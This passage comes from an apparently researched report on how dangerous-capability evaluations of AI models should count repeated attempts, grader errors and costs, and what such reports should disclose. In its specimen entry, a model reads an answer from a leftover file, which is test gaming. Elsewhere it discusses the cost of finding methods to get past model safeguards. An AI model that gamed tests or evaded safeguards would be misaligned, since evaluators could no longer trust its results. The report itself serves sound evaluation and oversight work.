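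For very rare behaviour, even a huge test may not help. Kaur considers a test of at most 100,000 attempts that has to distinguish a given rate of harmful output from half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test with no harmful outputs can't halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one. In such cases, Kaur advises the company to admit that the test can't show safety and to name the other evidence the company is relying on.

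Improving the search may be more useful than making it longer. In Kaur's illustration, a team of experts trying to bring out the harmful behaviour succeeds 90% of the time if the risk is high and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. If the team fails, the odds of high risk fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 answers, all harmless, to get equally strong evidence that the rate of harm is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. To know that the 90% is realistic, the evaluator has to try the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. The team's whole effort counts as one trial, even if it sends a hundred prompts, because it chooses each prompt after seeing the answers to earlier ones.

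### Would anything pass with enough attempts?

A common objection to pass@k is that almost any system will pass if it gets enough attempts and a perfect verifier. For example, a program needs no intelligence to open a four-digit lock within 10,000 tries, because it can try every combination.

The objection is valid for unlimited attempts, so k has to come from a real budget. With 100 tries, the same program has a 1% chance. But a weak system can also pass within a realistic budget if the task is easy, so the evaluator should compare the model with other ways to spend the same money. The following figures are invented.

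| What the actor buys for $10,000 | Chance of finding a flaw |
|---|---|
| 100 attempts with the new model, at 0.5% each | 39% |
| 109 attempts with an older, cheaper model, at 0.1% each | 10% |
| A program that tries random inputs | 5% |
| 100 hours of a human expert's time | 30% |

Here the new model adds 9 points for an actor who could hire the expert and 29 points for one who can't. Experts may refuse to work on a crime, so the second comparison is often more realistic. If the random program had also reached 39%, the model's success would mainly show that the task is easy, and the evaluator should look for a harder one. The danger to the program's users would remain, but would not be a reason to restrict this model in particular.

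Agents given the same number of attempts can cost different amounts to run. In the web-security experiment by Dhakal and colleagues, Codex solved 70 challenges in its first pass, and OpenCode, another coding agent using the same GPT-5 model, solved 57. A pass cost $27.71 with Codex and $11.93 with OpenCode. Two OpenCode passes together cost $23.86 and solved 67 challenges, so Codex's lead shrinks from 13 challenges to 3 when both have about the same budget.

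The comparison with specialised software shows the opposite problem, because similar scores hide a difference in cost. Codex solved a total of 81 challenges in two passes, one more than the published result for MAPTA, a system built for security testing that also used GPT-5. However, Codex's two passes cost $55.42, while MAPTA's run cost $21.38.

### Cost per success

The evaluator should also report the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. In the same experiment, a Codex attempt cost $0.15 on average when it succeeded and $0.505 when it failed. A whole pass cost $27.71 and produced 70 successes, or $0.40 per success, which is more than twice the average cost of a successful attempt.

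Averaging the cost per success over many tasks can make a stronger model look less dangerous. With the newer GPT-5.5, Codex cost $0.72 per success, but it solved 96 challenges per pass, compared with 70 for GPT-5. Part of the increase in cost comes from higher prices and harder challenges. Within GPT-5's limit of $0.75 per challenge, GPT-5.5 still solved 89, more than GPT-5 solved in two passes. Reporting costs for each task, or at least for each level of difficulty, would show this improvement.

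If the model never succeeds, the evaluator can report only a lower limit on the cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. When they found no such method, they used the rule of three and reported a cost of more than $14,200. They describe this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much, if such a method exists.

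That wording is too strong, because the formula gives an average cost and a lucky attacker could spend much less. If each attempt has the same chance of success, an attacker who can spend only a tenth of the average cost succeeds almost 10% of the time. Such a limit also rises with the number of failed attempts in the test, so a higher limit may only mean that the evaluator ran more attempts.

In the software example, 300 failures at $100 per attempt imply an average cost of at least about $10,000 per success. Although that equals the actor's whole budget, it still allows a 63% chance of success. To keep the chance at 10%, the average cost per success has to be about $95,000.

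## What should the report disclose?

Readers of an evaluation report often have a different actor in mind from the one the company chose, perhaps someone with more money or a worse verifier. A good report gives them enough numbers to work out that actor's chance of success. Several standards cover some of these numbers, but even the most detailed one omits a few that can change the result.

### STREAM

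McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and only information in the report itself counts. STREAM is voluntary, and it grades how well a company describes a test, not how good the test is. Version 1 was still current in October 2025, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

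Four of the criteria matter most for repeated attempts:

- Sampling strategy. The report must say briefly how the evaluator sampled the model's answers, for example by "Best-of-N". Full credit also requires the limits on time or tokens and settings such as temperature.
- Summary statistics. The evaluator chooses the most suitable ones, such as the mean or the maximum, and gets full credit for justifying the choice.
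- Number of runs. The report must give a measure of uncertainty, and for full credit the number of runs behind it.
- Grader validation. If a model grades the answers, the report must say whether anyone compared it with human experts or another automatic grader. Full credit requires a measure of agreement, or a reason for not checking.

STREAM also supplies example answers for companies to imitate. In the one on sampling, the evaluator generated five responses to each question and "selected the highest-scoring response for final evaluation". The example omits an important detail, who or what did the scoring, which leaves the same doubt as the "best of 32" label in Google's Deep Think card.

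The next line of the model answer adds that questions with low scores got up to three more responses, to a reworded prompt. So some questions had five responses and others had up to eight. The text fits three procedures that would produce different final scores. If each response is correct 20% of the time, the score would be 20% when selection is unrelated to correctness, 67% when the grader picks the best of five, and 83% when the grader also decides which questions get three more.

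A footnote to the criterion on runs has a similar problem. It says that for best-of-N results the number of runs "is implied and does not need to be restated". But "best of 5" gives only the number of responses per question, not the number of times the evaluator repeated the whole procedure. Google, for instance, made 64 short runs on RE-Bench to estimate the best of 43, and a reader needs both numbers to judge how precise the estimate is.

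One of STREAM's own sample tables omits the number of groups behind its best-of-5 results. The best-of-5 row gives a mean of 63.7% with a confidence interval, and a separate maximum of 81.9%, so the evaluator must have drawn several groups of five.

The number of runs matters most when a report gives the maximum score, because the maximum tends to rise with more runs. In another model answer, the scores average 47.3% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If they follow a bell curve, the best of five runs will average about 57%, and the best of a hundred about 68%.

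Even the word "maximum" is ambiguous. Suppose a test has 48 questions and a model has a 47% chance on each. In ten complete runs, the best run will score about 58% on average, but the model will answer over 99% of the questions correctly at least once. Both figures are a kind of maximum over ten runs, and only the second is a pass@10. (Real questions differ in difficulty, so the gap would usually be smaller.)

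A report must state which sampling strategy each threshold applies to. STREAM doesn't require this, though it asks which scores would rule a capability in or out and whether the company chose them before the test. One of its example answers treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the capability is absent. Under that threshold, the standard score of 47.3% in the sample table would clear the model, but the 63.7% it gets with more software, larger limits and best-of-5 would not. STREAM also asks for results under alternative conditions, but according to a footnote, changing the sampling strategy alone usually isn't enough to meet that criterion.

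The evaluator needs the grader's false-accept rate, but the criterion on graders requires a measure of agreement instead. In the example answer, three experts regraded a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades correlated at about 0.8 with the automatic ones. On a test where the model almost never succeeds, nearly all of those 192 responses would be wrong. Even if the grader had rejected every wrong one, its false-accept rate could still be 1.5%. At that rate, a model with no ability would have a pass@100 of nearly 80%.

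These gaps are easy to fix, and McCaslin and colleagues say they expect to revise the standard. They designed it for benchmarks, where most questions get a handful of responses, so it understandably gives little guidance on reporting a hundred attempts at one question.

### The NIST documents

The US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, has published one relevant report and drafts of two other documents. All are voluntary.

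One of the drafts, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. It still seems to be a draft, because a best-practice document published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, linked to the draft version.

The draft includes the "number of trials per test item" among the settings an evaluator should choose. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats this mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The objection is stronger for dangerous-capability tests, because the number of trials can play two roles. Going from 10 to 100 attempts per task makes an estimate of pass@1 more precise, while going from pass@10 to pass@100 changes the quantity being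 estimated. If a report gives only "100 trials", the reader can't tell whether they were used to estimate pass@1 or pass@100.

The Princeton researchers want every task run several times, and used five runs per task in their study of 14 models. They argue that an agent that always fails the same tasks is fairly easy to work around, while one that fails different tasks on each run is hard to deploy safely. An actor who can retry gets more from the inconsistent agent, so the order is reversed for misuse, as it was for Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators could support assessments of both reliability and misuse by publishing the number of successes for each task. The draft already suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual items, and the comment also asks for the variation between runs. However, five runs are too few to learn much about what an actor could achieve with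 a hundred attempts.

The comment also supports two other parts of the draft, the release of transcripts and the practice of qualifying claims. Transcripts let outsiders find problems that don't show up in a final score. On qualifying claims, the researchers would add that a single run can't establish reliable capability.

NIST's *New Report* summarizes AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication on statistics that distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the wider population, so a report should state which accuracy its interval describes. NIST also asks evaluators to disclose the statistical model they used and its assumptions. This disclosure is especially important when evaluators extrapolate pass@k from fewer than k attempts.

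An example from NIST shows how much information an average can leave out. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. Their results on the table questions were more consistent on any single question but varied more from one question to the next. As with the earlier benchmarks, this wider spread between questions means that repeated attempts would probably raise the score less on the table set.

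The other draft, on uplift studies, more directly addresses what a user can do. NIST opened it for comment on November 24, 2026, with a deadline of February 22 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026, where SI stands for super intelligence). Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with a task, compared with the tools they already have. Participants choose which of the model's answers to trust, so the result already includes the effect of their mistakes. A report must still disclose how often participants could query the model and what they could use to check its answers.

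### The EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest of these documents to law. Signing the Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

Companies that sign the Code submit a model report to the EU's AI Office. METR (2025) published a template for a company's safety framework, and an older version followed the Code's third draft. The template has sections on rigorous evaluations, qualified teams, adequate resources and the contents of model reports. An evaluation's rigour is hard to judge without the attempt counts and the selection rule, and a regulator is much better placed than the public to insist on them.

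### What evaluators have published

Published evaluations differ widely in how many attempts they allow and in what they do with the results.

| Evaluation | Attempts per task | How they became a score |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber challenges | 10 to 50 | Solved if any attempt succeeded |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, RE-Bench | 43 short runs or 16 long ones | Best score, or the average where the model can't see its score |
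| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, multiple-choice biology | 100 | Average |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, AI research tasks, according to Stein-Perlman | 1 | Result of that attempt |
| AISI, Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" | 10, with up to 100 million tokens each | Number of complete attacks, and average steps |

The AISI result is the easiest to reuse. AISI reports that three of ten attempts succeeded, so a reader can estimate the chance of at least one success in any number of attempts up to ten. Google's cyber scores don't allow this, because a challenge the model solved once in 50 attempts counts the same as one it solved every time.

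Where the information appears also matters. Under STREAM's single-document rule, Google's May 2025 model card would get no credit for the numbers of RE-Bench runs, because Google published them only in the later technical report.

Thresholds are even harder to find. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. None of the three fully described its elicitation or stated what results would have changed its conclusion. All three date from spring 2025, and each company has since released several models, so the comparison can't show whether the companies' current reports are better.

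### What to disclose

The items in the next table should let a reader recalculate the main result and see where it might be wrong. Items marked "Argument" follow from how selection and grading errors work, rather than from STREAM or NIST.

| Item | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The actor and the harm | Applying a novice's score to a skilled team, or the reverse | STREAM |
| The actor's attempt budget, including the cost of checks | Choosing a k that no real actor has, or one that flatters the model | Argument |
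| Attempts planned, made and discarded, separately from k | Mistaking a larger search for a better model | STREAM in part; NIST draft in part |
| Limits on each attempt | Mistaking an early cut-off for a lack of ability | STREAM |
| Whether later attempts could learn from earlier ones | Using the formula for independent attempts where it doesn't apply | Argument |
| Successes for each task | Hiding the spread of difficulty behind an average | NIST draft |
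| The selection rule, and what the selector could see | Reading a score that needed the answer key as a user's success rate | STREAM in part; argument |
| The verifier the actor is assumed to have, and its error rates | Treating pass@k as the chance of ending up with a correct attempt | Argument |
| The grader's false-accept and true-accept rates, with the sample sizes | Counting grading errors as rare successes, or missing real ones | STREAM asks for agreement; the rates are from argument |
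| How the score treats refusals and cheating | Changing the result through an unstated scoring choice | STREAM for refusals; argument for cheating |
| The number of set-ups tried, and how the evaluator chose one | Reporting the luckiest set-up as typical | Argument |
| The threshold, the k it applies to and the date of writing | Moving the line after seeing the score | STREAM; k from argument |
| Intervals and statistical assumptions | Treating zero successes, or an extrapolation, as certain | STREAM; NIST AI 800-3 |
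| What the report withholds, and who has seen it | Mistaking secrecy for independent checking | STREAM |

A company that can't provide all of this should start with the number of attempts, the successes for each task and the selection rule. Readers can make rough assumptions about a grader's error rate, but they can't guess how many attempts a reported maximum was taken from.

### A specimen entry

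The following entry uses invented numbers and the decision rule from the earlier example, in which an actor looks for a flaw in a private copy of a program.

> The company tested whether the model can find an exploitable flaw in one program. The assumed actor is a skilled person who can tell reliably whether a flaw is real and has $10,000, enough for 100 attempts at $10 each plus a $90 check of each result. On March 2, before the first run, the company filed its decision rule with a government institute. No confirmed success in 2,844 attempts would rule the capability out, where the company tolerates a 10% chance of at least one success in the actor's 100 attempts. Three or more successes in the first 100 attempts would rule it in. The company treats any other result as crossing the threshold. The model made 2,844 attempts without safeguards, each from a fresh start, with no feedback and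 a limit of 50 million tokens. The company had chosen this set-up from four candidates, using ten other programs. It discarded no attempts. The grader accepted seven attempts, and two experts read all seven and confirmed two, attempts 611 and 2,090. Four were grading errors. In the seventh, the model read the answer from a leftover file, which counts as a failure. In earlier testing, the grader accepted all 60 known correct attempts and 3 of 3,000 known wrong ones. Estimated pass@100 is 7%, with a 95% upper bound of 20%. The result is inconclusive, so the company is applying the stricter safeguards. The average cost to this actor would be about $142,000 per success. The company has withheld the program's name and the transcripts, but the institute has both and has regraded the seven accepted attempts and 200 others.

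Readers concerned about a different actor can reuse these counts. If a program could check the results for free, $10,000 would buy 1,000 attempts, and the estimated chance of success would be 58%. Readers who think the leftover file shouldn't count against the model can add a third success, which raises the estimate for 100 attempts to 10%. The entry leaves both questions open, but readers can quickly work out how much each one changes the estimate.

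### What disclosure costs

The specimen entry contains very little that would help an attacker, because attempt counts, error rates and thresholds are rarely dangerous in themselves. The danger lies mostly in the prompts, the transcripts and the methods for getting past safeguards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with safety-critical information, insights from adversarial testing that could help malicious actors, and test sets that might leak into training data.

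The verifier and the cost per success need more careful disclosure. In biology, a description of a cheap test that separates working designs from failures could help an attacker more than any single design. The report can give the verifier's error rates and cost without explaining how it works. Publishing a low cost per success draws attention to how affordable an attack is, a kind of risk that McCaslin and colleagues call an attention hazard. A company could publish a range, or only say which side of the threshold the figure falls on, and give the exact number to an outside body.

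A more ordinary problem is that once tasks are public, later models may train on them, and their scores then measure memory. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI, now renamed CAISSI. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't have seen them before. STREAM does ask for an example question and answer from each test, but it allows heavy redaction, and one example reveals little.

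A company can publish the successes for each task without revealing the tasks by giving each task a code number. Transcripts are harder to publish because a full transcript usually contains the task and often the solution. The Princeton researchers argue for releasing transcripts, but for dangerous capabilities, a company would do better to show them to a trusted reviewer.

Keeping an evaluation private also prevents outsiders from finding a broken grader, because they can't read the tests. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by reading them alongside the problem descriptions. If an evaluation is private, someone independent needs to check its tests in the same way.

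Disclosure is probably less work for developers than it looks. Evaluation software already records attempts, limits and results, so reporting them takes a few lines. McCaslin and colleagues drafted answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough, and they provide a three-page template. Items that need new measurements take the most work, above all the grader's false-accept rate, which may require thousands of known wrong attempts. If a company hasn't measured something, it can easily say so, and readers will at least know to be careful.

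### Disclosure to a trusted third party

STREAM uses attestation to handle hazardous details. A company may omit sensitive information from the public report without losing credit if it confirms that it has shared the information with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it.

The third party should state whether it saw the complete log of attempts, how many it graded again, how often it disagreed with the original grades, and whether it had the threshold before testing began. "We reviewed the evaluation" is too vague to be worth much, since it could mean an afternoon's reading. STREAM separately asks companies to describe notable disagreements over what the results mean, and these should include any the third party has.

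Governments already have some of the access they would need. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test models before release and after deployment. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements also cover testing in classified settings.

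A government evaluator with access only to the model can make new attempts and estimate the success rate independently, but it can't find out how many set-ups the company tried or how many runs it discarded. For that, it needs the complete logs and the independent count of attempts described earlier.

A third party can also keep the test data and run the test. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme in which NIST runs models on hidden datasets in an isolated environment, so that developers can't train on the questions. Its first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. This arrangement would also suit dangerous-capability tests, provided NIST publishes its attempt counts and grader errors, as it would expect a company to.

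A third-party evaluator that depends on a company for payment or for access to its next model has a reason to soften its statement. ISED asks evaluators to signal potential conflicts of interest. They should also state in the attestation who paid for the work and whether the company could edit or block it.
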